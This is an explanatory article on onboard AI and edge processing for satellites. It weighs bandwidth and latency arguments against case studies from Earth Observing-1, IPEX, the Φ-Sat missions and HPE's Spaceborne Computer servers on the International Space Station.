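# Edge processing on the International Space Station and the case for onboard AI in small satellites

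## What it means to process data aboard a satellite

Edge processing is computing on or near the device that collects the data. On an Earth-observing satellite, this means the spacecraft's own computer analyses an image before any of it goes to the ground. Onboard AI is a narrower term for using that computer to run models trained on data, such as a neural network that marks the clouds in an image.

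NASA has flown trained models in orbit since 2004, one of them on a satellite ten centimetres across. In the 2020s, researchers also began to run them on commercial chips aboard the International Space Station. They were trying to change the usual arrangement, in which a satellite records data and people on the ground analyse it.

### One image, from sensor to user

Suppose a satellite photographs a volcano. An onboard recorder stores the sensor's readings until the satellite comes into view of a ground station. The satellite stays in view for a few minutes, a period called a contact or pass. During the contact, it sends its stored data over the downlink, the radio or laser link from spacecraft to ground, and receives new commands. Computers on the ground correct the raw readings for the instrument's known errors, and an analyst or a program looks for lava. If there is lava and somebody wants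 another picture, the operators write a new sequence of commands, send it at a later contact and wait until the orbit brings the satellite back over the volcano.

Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite launched in 2000 to test new imaging instruments, recorded more than 20 gigabits per observation across all its instruments. A typical spacecraft in low Earth orbit has eight ten-minute contacts with the ground a day, according to *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005). For the other 22 hours and 40 minutes, nobody can send it a command or receive anything from it unless a relay satellite is available.

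In edge processing, the onboard computer searches the image for lava before the downlink. It reads part of the image back from the recorder and runs a detector on it. If the detector is a trained model, running it on new data is called inference. Training takes far more computation and is usually done on the ground, although Izzo, Meoni and colleagues (2022) also include onboard learning in the field in *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications*.

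The spacecraft can use the result to send an alert, or to discard a cloudy image and save storage and downlink. *Rapid Multi-Mission Deployment of Convolutional Neural Network and Spectral Algorithm Flight Software* (Zilberstein, Candela et al., 2025) describes both uses and a more ambitious one, in which the satellite looks ahead along its path to decide whether the main picture is worth taking. Earth Observing-1 could also rewrite its own schedule to photograph the volcano again.

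Volcanic activity typically filled 5 to 30 pixels of an Earth Observing-1 image measuring 256 by 1,024. By sending only those pixels, their locations and a few key spectral values, the team could cut the data by three to four orders of magnitude. But in the scenario that Chien and colleagues describe, the satellite never sends down images in which the detector finds no activity, so nobody on the ground can check whether the detector missed something. Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues (2006), in *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft*, argue that onboard analysis need not match the quality of analysis on the ground, because scientists can study the full data later. That is a good argument only for images that the satellite doesn't delete.

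### What a small satellite can carry

A small satellite, or smallsat, has a mass of at most a few hundred kilograms, though usage differs. *Towards Space Edge Computing and Onboard AI for Real-Time Teleoperations* (Gardill, Kinsner and colleagues, 2023) reserves "small sats" for satellites of 601 to 1,200 kg and uses separate names for lighter ones. A CubeSat is a small satellite made of standard cubes, or units, 10 cm on a side.

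Engineers treat size, weight and power as a single constraint because more power requires a bigger solar panel or battery, which adds size and weight. The satellite also has to radiate the heat its computer gives off, since there is no air to carry it away. The Intelligent Payload Experiment (IPEX), a one-unit CubeSat from 2013, generated 1 to 1.5 watts in sunlight. Its image-processing computer drew less than 1 watt, but that could still be most of the supply. According to *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload EXperiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014), electrical noise from that computer's circuit board also weakened the satellite's reception of commands, so operators had to set aside separate periods for computing and listening.

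The choice of processor matters as much as the power supply. A radiation-hardened processor is designed or manufactured to withstand space radiation. A commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) processor is made for phones, cameras or servers and has no such protection. Hardened processors are slower. Those on Earth Observing-1 each ran about 8 million instructions per second, when a desktop computer ran 2,000 to 3,000 million. The gap has persisted. Gardill and colleagues report that a program for analysing spectra ran 59 times faster on the Snapdragon 855, a phone chip, than on the RAD750, a processor common on spacecraft. But a passing particle is more likely to corrupt the faster chip's memory or destroy the chip.

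### Onboard AI and its neighbours

Spacecraft acted on their own long before they carried trained models. Earth Observing-1's basic flight software, for instance, would shut down an instrument that had stayed on too long. In this kind of rule-based autonomy, an engineer writes the condition and the action, and another engineer can read and check them. A trained model has no such list of rules to read, so confidence in it has to come mostly from tests on data. The term "artificial intelligence" hides this difference because it covers both kinds of software. *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload Experiment CubeSat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday et al., 2017) lists IPEX's trained classifier and its programmed scheduler together as artificial intelligence, which was normal usage in a field that had long treated planning as a branch of AI.

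Other software runs satellites from the ground. The IPEX team used a planning program on Earth to schedule several days of operations in advance. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has also built "sensorwebs", in which computers on the ground download data, analyse them and order follow-up observations. News reports often confuse these ground systems with decisions made in orbit. SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake* describes how an AI system directed Earth Observing-1 to photograph the Ethiopian volcano Erta Ale before volcanologists asked for pictures. But the first detection came from another satellite, so the episode is poor evidence for what Earth Observing-1 could detect by itself.

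Orbital data centres have drawn most of the recent attention. In late November 2026 the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites for this purpose, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Days later Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reported that Nvidia had unveiled a computing platform for SpaceX's Starmind satellites. Orbital data centres are meant to sell computing to users on Earth, whose data go up for processing and come back down. Their reason for being in orbit is sunlight for power, whereas an imaging satellite computes in orbit because it collects its data there. Orbital data centres could also process satellite images if imaging satellites sent them by laser. Even so, they are designed around their computers, which makes them a poor guide to what fits in a CubeSat.

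### Earth Observing-1: a programmed system with one trained part

In 2003 a team led by JPL began loading new software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, onto Earth Observing-1, which had been in orbit for more than two years. Most of the software was programmed by hand. From April 2004 it could carry out every step from taking an image to making a new observation without help from the ground, and it guided the satellite for more than twelve years.

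The planner, CASPER, worked from a description of the spacecraft that engineers had written. If two planned observations together needed more power than the satellite had, CASPER registered a conflict and tried a fixed set of repairs, such as moving or deleting one of them, until no conflict remained. A detailed plan for a full week would have taken about 224 megabytes of memory, and the limit was 32, so CASPER kept a rough plan for the week and worked out the details only about six hours ahead. Another program, SCL, used scripts and if-then rules to turn the plan into commands. For the first detectors of lava, floods and ice, scientists inspected images and chose the spectral bands and thresholds themselves.

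The trained part, a support vector machine, came into use in September 2004. This kind of classifier places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples on either side. Castano and colleagues trained it on fifty hand-labelled images to mark each pixel as water, ice, land, snow or cloud. They kept the boundaries linear, which made it somewhat less accurate but let the satellite's slow processor score a pixel with eleven multiplications and eleven additions per class.

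On fifty other images, with about 91 million pixels, the support vector machine labelled 81.3% of pixels correctly, and a classifier that an expert had built by hand labelled 82.9% correctly. If the pixels that each left unlabelled count as water, the support vector machine leads by 83.8% to 83.0%. In December 2004 the support vector machine redirected the satellite for the first time. On 1 December it detected open water among the sea ice near South Georgia, a sign that the ice was breaking up, and the satellite photographed the place again on 3 December. *An Onboard Autonomous Response Prototype for an Earth Observing Spacecraft* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2015) gives the software's response time as about one hour, so most of the two-day delay was probably the time it took for the satellite's orbit to bring it back within view of the place. The satellite could photograph a given place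 in daylight at most five times in sixteen days.

The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well both classifiers performed, because 59% of the test pixels were land, which is easy to classify. Of the pixels labelled as ice, only 39.9% were ice for the support vector machine and 53.3% for the handmade classifier. A programmed rule applied to the classified pixels made the system usable. It reported a break-up if cloud and unlabelled pixels made up less than 60% of the scene, and if snow and ice made up less than 86% of the snow, ice and water together. Proportions over a whole scene can stay fairly accurate even when many pixels are mislabelled, but it is hard to judge how accurate they were here because Castano and colleagues give no rate of false alarms or missed break-ups.

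The team also limited the harm a wrong answer could do. The experiment ran on the satellite's second processor, separate from the one that controlled the spacecraft, and several layers of software enforced the same safety limits. To keep an instrument from overheating, CASPER paired every switch-on with a switch-off, SCL sent its own switch-off command if the instrument stayed on too long, and the flight software would shut it down if both failed. A mislabelled scene could waste or lose an observation, but it could damage the satellite only if the error got past all these programmed checks.

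### IPEX: a forest trained on four photographs

IPEX, a much smaller spacecraft, ran some of the same software. JPL and California Polytechnic State University flew IPEX from December 2013 to January 2015. CASPER again did the planning, and it kept the image-processing computer from running for a while whenever the battery fell too low.

The best-documented trained component was a random forest, which combined the estimates of sixteen decision trees. Each tree applied a branching series of simple tests to pairs of nearby pixels. The forest classified pixels as clear ground or sea, cloud, the hazy edge of the planet, or black space. The team trained it before launch on four hand-labelled photographs from a high-altitude balloon. Chien and colleagues show two images from orbit that it classified with more than 95% accuracy, each in less than a minute. It failed over dark terrain and in strong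 sun glare, as they had expected. The two images, both taken in favourable conditions, show that a model trained on balloon pictures can work in orbit, but they are far too few to establish how often it does.

Another program on IPEX needed no training. It scored each region of an image by how much its brightness differed from its surroundings and saved the five highest-scoring regions as thumbnails. In one image, these included three lakes in Tibet. By April 2014 this program had produced 5,920 thumbnails and the random forest 3,290. Simple arithmetic on colour bands had produced 17,108 images and histograms, more than the other two combined.

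### The space station as a laboratory

Computers on the International Space Station work under much easier conditions than those on small satellites. The station's solar arrays supply tens of kilowatts, liquid loops carry heat to large radiators, and relay satellites keep it in contact with the ground for most of each orbit. Astronauts can restart a machine or replace a part, and cargo capsules bring equipment home for inspection. An experimenter can send up an ordinary computer, see what goes wrong and send corrected software soon afterwards. JPL tested two commercial AI chips there in this way, using Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Spaceborne Computer-2 as the host.

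A CubeSat has a few watts of power, short contacts with the ground and no crew to restart its computer. It may also receive more radiation than the station's computers do. As Gardill and colleagues point out, the station's structure shields its processors, and its orbit does not cross the polar regions. Earth Observing-1 flew nearly 300 km higher and, like many imaging satellites, passed close to both poles. A successful run on the station is therefore good evidence that the software works, but weaker evidence of how long the same chip would last on a small satellite.

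### The argument as premises

The case for onboard AI on small satellites needs most or all of the following to be true:

- Sensors produce more data than the link to the ground can carry.
- Some answers lose their value before the next contact.
- A computer that fits a small satellite can produce those answers.
- The computer keeps working in the radiation of the satellite's orbit.
- The model is accurate on the data that the satellite collects in orbit, even where they differ from its training data.
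- The rest of the spacecraft can contain the model's errors.

A mission has enough reason to process data aboard if either its downlink is full or it needs answers urgently. The computer and the model, however, must meet every requirement, because missing even one can cause the project to fail.

Onboard AI is worth its extra risk only if training saves experts' time, gives better answers, or handles tasks for which nobody can write adequate rules. A full link or the need for an urgent answer is not a reason to prefer a trained model to a programmed one. On Earth Observing-1, the handmade classifier did about as well as the support vector machine, but the machine-learning classifiers took about a tenth as much of the experts' time.

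## Limited bandwidth and delayed contact as reasons to compute in orbit

A satellite may process its own data because the link to the ground has too little bandwidth, or because the next contact comes too late. These problems need different remedies, though people often conflate them because both concern the downlink. A faster radio sends more data in each contact but doesn't shorten the hours between contacts.

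### How much a link can carry

The amount of data that a satellite can send in a day is the product of three numbers:

daily downlink = data rate × length of a contact × contacts per day

For example, a small satellite with a 100 Mbit/s radio and five eight-minute contacts a day can transmit for 2,400 seconds a day, enough to send 240 gigabits, or 30 GB. If its camera produces 1 Gbit/s and runs for 20 minutes a day, it collects 150 GB, five times what the radio can send.

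One remedy is to delete pictures of clouds, which cover around two thirds of the Earth's surface according to The Next Web's *Inside the world's first AI-powered satellite* (2020). If two thirds of the scenes are cloudy and the satellite deletes all of them without a mistake, 50 GB remain, which is still 20 GB a day too much. The operators would also have to compress the remaining images to three fifths of their size, use the camera less or pay for more contact time. Compressing everything to a fifth of its size would close the gap without a filter, so it is fairer to compare a cloud filter with good compression than with sending raw data.

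Storage helps only briefly. Without a filter, the satellite in the example accumulates 120 GB a day that it cannot send, which fills a one-terabyte recorder in just over eight days. The satellite should send the most interesting images first, but if the surplus is permanent, it eventually has to delete those at the back of the queue.

Satellites differ widely in how much data they can send to the ground. SpIRIT, an Australian nanosatellite launched in December 2023, has four ten-minute windows a day with its two-way ground station, and a second station that only receives. *Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (Ortiz del Castillo, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) puts the share left for its cameras at 1 MB a day. One uncompressed colour image is 28 times that size. Muon Space, a company that builds satellite constellations, sends about 5 TB a day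 from each spacecraft by radio, according to Payload's *Muon Space Will Tap into Starlink's Laser Network*. That is five million times the allowance of SpIRIT's cameras. A general case for computing on small satellites therefore shouldn't assume that bandwidth is scarce, although it is on some missions.

### The space station's DNA result

The most quoted figures for the bandwidth argument come from the International Space Station. According to HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise drives innovation at the extreme edge* (2022), 1.8 GB of raw DNA sequence data used to take an average of 12.2 hours to reach the ground. Using Spaceborne Computer-2, HPE's commercial servers on the station, researchers processed the same data in six minutes and sent the 92 KB result down in two seconds. HPE calls this a 20,000-fold speed-up.

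The number is about right for both data size and transfer time, since 1.8 GB is roughly 19,600 times 92 KB and 12.2 hours is roughly 22,000 times two seconds. The link was hardly any faster, as both transfers ran at between 300 and 400 kbit/s. But a researcher also has to wait for the processing, and the new total of six minutes and two seconds is about 120 times shorter than the 12.2-hour transfer. The true gain is slightly larger because the old route also needed processing time on the ground after the data arrived. Nearly all of the remaining wait is computing time, so the way to shorten it is to use a faster computer rather than a faster link.

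Sending the data is also only one step between collecting a sample and getting a result. ISS National Lab (2022) describes an experiment in which a DNA sequencer processed a swab of bacteria from the station, and IBM software on the same HPE computer automatically analysed the output. The analysis was finished within eight hours, whereas investigators had traditionally waited weeks. The eight hours and HPE's six minutes probably cover different parts of the work. The weeks included processing in data centres on Earth, so some of the improvement may have come from automating the analysis, which would also have been possible on the ground.

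The saving holds only if nobody needs the rest of the data. No lossless compression could shrink the data 20,000-fold, so a researcher who wants to repeat the analysis with a better program still needs the original file, which takes as long to send as before.

### Φ-Sat-1 and the cost of a wrong deletion

The European Space Agency (ESA) applied the same idea to clouds with Φ-Sat-1 (Phi-Sat-1), launched in September 2020. According to *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida et al., 2021), it was the first satellite to run a deep neural network on a dedicated accelerator chip in orbit. A deep network passes an image through many layers of learned filters. The chip was Intel's Myriad 2, a commercial computer vision processor, and the camera was hyperspectral, meaning it recorded many narrow bands of light.

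Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues (2020, *CloudScout*) had to train the network before the new camera had taken any pictures, so they used 21,546 images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. They altered these to resemble the new camera's output and added a noisy copy of each. The chip's software accepted only three bands, so they chose the three most informative of Sentinel-2's thirteen. They first trained the network to pick out images that were at least 30% cloud, which taught it what clouds look like. Then they raised the threshold to 70% and retrained only the final layers. The satellite was to send down only images below that threshold.

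On a board with the same type of chip, the network classified an image in 325 milliseconds at 1.8 watts, using about 0.6 joules, which even a CubeSat can spare. The network classified 92% of images correctly and wrongly marked 1% of all images as cloudy, within the mission's limit of 1.2%. It would therefore have deleted about 1.7% of the clear images, and it would have kept 17% of the cloudy ones. At those rates, the satellite in the worked example would have about 66 GB to send instead of 50 GB.

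All of these results come from ground tests on simulated images. The team calculated them on the full set of 43,092 images, including the network's training images, so they probably overstate its performance somewhat.

The mission set a strict limit on false positives because the two kinds of error have different consequences. If the satellite keeps a cloudy image, it wastes some downlink, and someone on the ground can delete the image later. If it deletes a clear image, nobody can get the image back. The team therefore doubled the penalty in training for calling a clear image cloudy. If *y* is 1 for a cloudy image and 0 for a clear one, and *p* is the network's estimated probability of cloud, the penalty for one image is

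−[*y* log *p* + 2(1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the true chance that an image is cloudy is *q*. The average penalty is lowest when *p* = *q* / (2 − *q*), which equals one half when *q* is two thirds. An ideal network trained this way, with its cut-off at one half, would therefore delete an image only if the chance that it was cloudy was greater than two thirds.

This reasoning is sound when the link has spare capacity. It is weaker in the worked example, because even the clear images exceed the link's capacity. If a clear image is wrongly deleted, another clear image is sent in its place, but a cloudy image kept by mistake takes a place that a clear one could have used. Keeping cloudy images therefore reduces the number of clear images delivered more than deleting clear ones does. Deleting clear images is still worse if one image, such as a picture of a new eruption, can matter much more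 than another. Deletion also hides the network's mistake from the people on the ground.

The average error rate also doesn't show which kinds of scene the network gets wrong. The team tested it on 24 difficult scenes with salt lakes, snow or ice, and it classified 16 correctly. Sixteen of the 24 images were clear enough to keep, and the network would have wrongly deleted two of them. Both showed ice, one at the Aral Sea and one at Lake Erie, and the network gave probabilities of 99% and 96% that they were cloudy. The Next Web described Φ-Sat-1 as a mission to monitor polar ice and soil moisture, and for such a mission, mistaking ice for cloud is a more serious problem than the 1% figure suggests.

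Intel reported that the satellite at first saved every image along with the network's decision, so that people on the ground could check the decisions. ESA's *Cloud mask from Φ-sat-1* (2020) then announced that the satellite had successfully filtered its data before downlink. This is evidence that the filter worked in flight, but it does not show that the 92% figure held there.

### Compressing instead of deleting

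The CloudScout team acknowledged that deleting an image loses everything in it, including any clear ground between the clouds. Deletion also rules out techniques that reconstruct the hidden surface from other dates or bands.

Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks*, measured this loss on the ground. They applied the 70% rule to 501 small Sentinel-2 images using their own cloud detector, and the rule deleted 5.4% of all the clear pixels. Of that, 3.1 percentage points came from images the detector wrongly placed above the threshold. The other 2.3 points came from clear patches in images that really were more than 70% cloud, which the rule would have deleted even with a perfect detector. On a second set of images, labelled by experts, the loss rose to 21%, mostly because of the detector's mistakes. They had not retrained the detector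 for the second set, which resembles the situation of a team whose satellite has only just reached orbit and who cannot yet retrain theirs.

An alternative is to keep every image but use fewer bits for the clouds. During training, a cloud detector is used to give errors over clear ground more weight than errors over cloud. This builds the preference into the compressor, so it needs no detector in orbit. At equal quality over clear ground, it used 39% fewer bytes than the same compressor trained without the weighting, and 62% fewer than the JPEG 2000 image format. It took 19.6 milliseconds to compress each small image, while the cloud detector alone took 36.9.

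That makes deletion look hard to justify, at least on a satellite that can run the compressor. But the team ran it on a computer module set to 15 watts, and a one-unit CubeSat like IPEX generates at most 1.5 watts. The method also blurs clouds, so the images would be no use to a scientist who studies them. Some missions cannot accept any blurring. Bayer, Priest and Tözün (2023) built an image processor for Danish student CubeSats, and they point out in *Reaching the Edge of the Edge* that a pixel in such images already covers tens or hundreds of metres. Lossy compression would remove more detail, whereas filtering leaves the chosen images intact.

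People on the ground can also choose which images to download. SpIRIT compresses its pictures with JPEG XL, which lets operators reconstruct a rough version from as little as the first 1% of a file. Early in the mission, they used 2 kB thumbnails, small enough to download tens of them a day, to see which pictures had come out well. This requires no trained model, but the full image stays aboard until someone has checked the thumbnail and has to wait for at least one more contact. The method therefore suits a satellite that is short of bandwidth, but not one whose users need images quickly.

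### What Φ-Sat-2 has reported

ESA's next satellite in the series, Φ-Sat-2, is a six-unit CubeSat launched in August 2024. Its programs include a cloud filter, image compression and detectors for ships, wildfires and marine pollution. The team originally planned to send down mainly the results of these programs. According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025), the team changed the plan during the nine months of checks after launch and now gives users the corrected images themselves, known as Level 1 data, because developers needed them to build and train their software.

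*Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns what normal sea looks like and flags departures from it, such as algal blooms or sediment plumes. It divides an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels into 16,384 patches and scores each one. With eight bands at 12 bits, the image takes up about 200 MB. A map of the scores at one byte each would take 16 KB, a theoretical 12,000-fold saving comparable to the DNA result.

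The team trained the program before launch on simulated images, and it ran successfully on several images aboard the satellite. But when the team tried it on two real images, it marked large areas of ordinary sea as anomalous, mostly as sediment. The simulated images were made from Sentinel-2 data, whose pixels are at least twice as wide as those in the real images, and the real images' brightness values had not been converted in the same way. If the satellite had sent down only the score maps, operators on the ground would have received many false alarms and had little to correct them with.

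The team instead labelled 24 real images and retrained the program on 16 of them. On the other eight, each stage scored above 94% on F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. Eight images are a small test, and the scoring was lenient where the labels were ambiguous. The team also ran the test on the ground. As of October 2026, uploading the retrained version to the satellite was still the next step.

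These results weaken the case for deleting data early in a mission, when a model is least reliable and its developers need real images most. A mission could start by sending everything it can, as Φ-Sat-1 did, and delete more as the evidence accumulates. Later, it could send a random sample of what it would otherwise delete. In the worked example, a 1% sample of the 100 GB of cloudy scenes would be 1 GB a day, about a thirtieth of the downlink. Operators could use that sample to estimate how often the filter was wrong, though they would still lose the other images.

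Operators also have to send corrections up to the satellite, and the uplink is often slower than the downlink. CloudScout's designers kept its network to 2.1 MB so that they could replace it from the ground. SpIRIT can receive only 100 to 200 KB a day, so it would need between ten days and three weeks to receive a new network of that size.

### How long an answer can wait

If the five contacts in the worked example are evenly spaced, the gaps between them last four hours and forty minutes, and data recorded at a random moment waits a little over two hours on average for the next contact. Doubling the data rate would not shorten that wait. Replacing the five eight-minute contacts with ten four-minute ones would halve the wait, but the satellite could still send only 30 GB a day.

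A two-hour wait is too long for some fires. Muon Space's FireSat constellation, for example, aims to deliver data within 40 minutes of observation. Steve Chien, who leads JPL's artificial intelligence group, explains in NASA's *New AI algorithms streamline data processing for space-based instruments* (2022) that a large image may take a day to reach the ground and be processed, although identifying a wildfire doesn't require all of it. Onboard analysis can put a short alert at the front of the queue, which avoids the wait behind other data and the processing time on the ground. The spacecraft must still wait for contact with the ground unless it uses a relay satellite or acts on its own decision.

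Published comparisons do not always separate these delays. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares European services that map burnt land with HEO, a group of small satellites in Italy's IRIDE programme. The European fire information system takes days to deliver its first information, and the emergency mapping service takes hours. HEO aims to deliver it in minutes to hours, with some of the processing done aboard. But the European fire system works in periodic processing cycles, so some of its delay is unrelated to the downlink. HEO's figure is also only a target, because the team was still integrating an onboard burnt-area model into the service. Floods and fires remain the most persuasive cases for onboard processing in low Earth orbit, since an early map can change what rescuers do, but the evidence so far does not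 isolate how many minutes it saves.

Waits are longer at other planets. Controllers typically send new commands to a Mars rover about once a day and to an orbiter about once a week. A signal takes up to 20 minutes to travel each way, according to Blocks and Files, but most of the wait comes from planning activities, checking commands and finding antenna time. If a whirlwind passes a rover in the afternoon, it will be gone long before the next day's commands arrive. An orbiter that could recognise such a brief event might photograph it again on a later orbit, days before its controllers could have asked. The case for onboard recognition is weaker for a new impact crater, one of JPL's intended targets, because the crater will still be there the following week.

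The deadline also determines how fast the onboard computer has to be. Bayer and colleagues calculated the time available per image for DISCO2, a planned three-unit CubeSat that would photograph the Arctic. The computer has 4.4 seconds if each result is to influence the next picture, 72 seconds if the satellite stores its pictures and analyses them during the rest of the orbit, and 270 seconds if it photographs only Greenland and spreads the work over the day. A mission that only needs to save bandwidth can therefore use a processor about sixty times slower than a mission that has to react at once. For many CubeSats, that difference may determine whether the satellite can power the computer.

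### Faster links and what they leave to do

Better links could remove much of the need for onboard processing. Muon Space is fitting its satellites with SpaceX's "mini laser" terminals, which connect to the Starlink network at 25 Gbit/s over distances of up to 4,000 km. At that rate, the 150 GB in the worked example would take 48 seconds to send. Starlink would relay the data between satellites and down to a ground station, delivering them to the operators within minutes. Payload quotes Muon's chief technology officer, Pascal Stang: "We no longer have to be selective about which data we bring down."

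The relay addresses both arguments, because the satellite no longer has to wait until it passes over a ground station. Muon expects the delay to fall from an average of 20 minutes to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Starlink and Muon fuse space lasers and satellites*. Even 20 minutes is much shorter than the two hours in the worked example, so good ground coverage can shorten the delay considerably without a relay. The drop to almost nothing is the company's forecast, and Via Satellite (2025) reported that the first Muon satellite with a Starlink terminal was due for launch in the first quarter of 2027.

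Other companies are building relays. Kepler Communications opened a commercial laser relay service in August 2026 (Jamison, *Kepler Launches Commercial Optical Data Relay Service*, 2026). By December it had raised $430 million for a fleet with 100 Gbit/s links, according to SatNews' *Kepler Communications Raises $430 Million Series D* (2026).

A satellite can also send data straight to the ground by laser. A NASA payload the size of a tissue box reached 200 Gbit/s this way, fast enough to send the 150 GB in six seconds, according to Rojas (2026), in *A 200 gigabit laser link beamed from a tissue box sized satellite*. The payload had no steering mechanism, so the whole satellite had to turn to aim the beam. A satellite built like that may have to interrupt its observations to send them. In November, ERMIS-3, an eight-unit CubeSat, contacted a ground station in Greece by laser. ESA (2026) called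 the operation complex and noted that clouds can block such a link entirely. Clouds affect relays less because the laser beam between two satellites stays above the weather.

The bandwidth argument is much weaker for a satellite that can carry and power a relay terminal. A cloud filter might still save money if the relay operator charges by the gigabyte, but the mission would have little reason to risk deleting good images. It could also produce burnt-area maps on the ground, where computers can run larger models and repeat the analysis when a better model becomes available. The argument remains strong for satellites with as little bandwidth as SpIRIT or as little power as IPEX.

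Some work would have to stay aboard even with an excellent link. A satellite that looks ahead for gaps in the clouds has about 90 seconds to find one and turn its camera towards it. An automatic system on the ground might reply in that time over a continuous relay, but any interruption would make the satellite miss the picture, and Muon promises delivery only within minutes.

Attitude control and the first response to a fault should also run on board, because the satellite needs them most when the link is down. A laser link strengthens the case, since a tumbling satellite cannot keep its narrow beam on a relay and so loses the fast link when its operators most need to see what is wrong.

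Beyond Earth orbit, the time a signal takes to travel limits how quickly a spacecraft can get help. Faster links would let it send more data, and more frequent planning could shorten the wait for new commands, but neither would reduce the travel time. A lander on Mars that needs help with a hazard may have to wait 40 minutes for a reply, even if somebody on Earth answers immediately.

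## Commercial servers on the space station: the Spaceborne Computer missions

Long signal delays also made NASA want more computing power aboard crewed spacecraft. The magazine Tech Briefs traces the Spaceborne Computer to Rupak Biswas of NASA's Ames Research Center, who proposed flying a current processor, seeing how radiation affected it and correcting the errors in software. NASA approached Silicon Graphics International, a supercomputer maker that HPE bought soon afterwards. A NASA manager described the machine as "owned and funded by HPE" in HPCwire's *HPE Spaceborne Computer Tackles Next Challenge* (2018). The ISS National Lab, which manages at least half of the US research capacity on the station, sponsored the mission.

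HPE wanted to know whether unmodified servers could run for a year with only software to protect them. A year is roughly the length of a flight to Mars, according to the data-centre publication DCD. The commercial reason for trying, given in *Spaceborne Computer Team, Overview & Update* (Fernandez, 2017), was that a hardened flight computer had one or two older-generation processor cores and cost around $200,000, while HPE's machine had 32 current cores and cost far less. Mark Fernandez, who led the software work, later said that the longest life anyone had publicly predicted for the machine was four days.

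### Two servers in a locker

Spaceborne Computer-1 consisted of two servers from HPE's Apollo 40 line, with 20 solid-state disks between them. HPE repackaged the servers to fit a NASA locker but did not change the electronics. NASA supplied inverters to convert the station's direct current to the alternating current the servers needed, and a water loop removed the heat. The package weighed 56 kg. It launched on 14 August 2017, and an astronaut installed it a month later.

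*On the Edge of the Edge* (Smith, 2021), an article for the ISS National Lab, reports that the team kept two identical servers on Earth as controls. The team ran the same benchmarks on Earth and in orbit, then compared the answers and running times. One benchmark, Linpack, measures how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations. The machine in orbit reached 1.1 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) and finished the test in less than one trip around the Earth. The team also ran one of the two servers in orbit as fast as possible and the other as slowly as possible, expecting the slow one to make fewer errors.

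### Hardening with software

HPE's engineers did not try to predict every way in which space might damage a server. They asked what the consequences of damage would be and wrote software to limit them. It worked in steps:

1. A monitoring program compared readings from the hardware with set limits.
2. If a reading went outside its limits, the program alerted the team on the ground and slowed the server down.
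3. If the problem persisted, the program put the server into idle.
4. As a last resort, it switched the server off.

In Smith's article, Fernandez explains the order: "You would rather be running slowly than not running at all". The software had to take these steps without help because the station often lost contact with the ground. A log from 22 March 2018, which Fernandez later added to the slides, shows six interruptions of 1 to 16 minutes within about five hours.

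Memory errors needed different treatment. A server's memory stores extra check bits with the data. If a particle flips one bit (a single-event upset), the memory hardware can use the check bits to find and reverse the change, so the error is correctable. If two bits flip in the same small group, the hardware can usually detect the damage but not repair it. Eng Lim Goh, the mission's principal investigator at HPE, worried that correctable errors might build up until one became uncorrectable. In The Register's *HPE's Eng Lim Goh on spaceborne computers, NASA medals*, Goh says that once the errors had passed a threshold, the software waited for the next correction and then retired the page, the block of memory around the faulty bit. The server kept running with slightly less memory.

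"Hardening with software" therefore describes only part of the protection. The check bits, the spare power supplies and the disks that held duplicate copies of the data were all hardware. HPE had these because it started from servers designed for data centres. A small satellite built around a phone chip may have none of them.

Accounts also differ on how the software dealt with radiation. ISS National Lab's *HPE’s Spaceborne Computer Achieves One Year of Successful Operations on the ISS* (2018) says that the software slowed the computer during a high-radiation event. But Smith reports that the system could not identify the cause of a problem, and Goh described responding to solar storm warnings as something for the future. The software probably reacted to symptoms such as memory errors, whatever their cause.

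### What happened in orbit

According to HPE, neither server produced a wrong result. DCD reports that they completed more than 50,000 runs. They had more correctable errors than the machines on the ground, which the team attributed to radiation, but the hardware caught all of them. The fast and slow servers had about the same number of these errors.

HPE took this as good news, since speed did not seem to make errors more likely. It also means that slowing down probably did little to protect against flipped bits. If two servers have the same number of errors per day and one takes twice as long per job, the slower one has twice as many errors per job. The comparison is also rough, with only one server at each speed and no published counts. If each server had recorded about 100 errors, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of 20, so a modest effect of speed might have gone unnoticed.

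The lower settings were more clearly useful when the station ran short of power or cooling. Fernandez told DCD that the computer had to use less power several times because cooling was limited. He also said the team put the servers into idle when power was severely limited. Small satellites have these problems too, and they are unrelated to radiation. IPEX's planner, for example, paused image processing when the battery ran low.

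Most of the interruptions that HPE describes began outside the computer. A false fire alarm caused an emergency shutdown, NASA had to replace an inverter, and an astronaut's knee hit the emergency power switch. After the accident with the switch, the servers resumed where they had stopped and lost no data. Goh counted four reboots in all. In awarding the project a medal, NASA nevertheless praised a year of operation "without requiring a reset". The two statements agree only if NASA did not count restarts caused by events outside the computer.

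The disks did much worse than the processors, with nine of the 20 failing. Goh suspected the controllers, the chips that manage the disks, more than the memory itself, because some of the disks came back after a reboot. The difference would matter to a satellite designer, who can restart a stuck controller by switching the power off and on but cannot fix worn-out memory. HPE had planned to have its suppliers examine the returned parts, but Fernandez told DCD in early 2021 that the pandemic had prevented any significant failure analysis. Smith blames the space environment for the failures but gives no count for the disks in the ground machines, so it is unclear how many would have failed anyway. One of the four power supplies also failed, and its spare took over.

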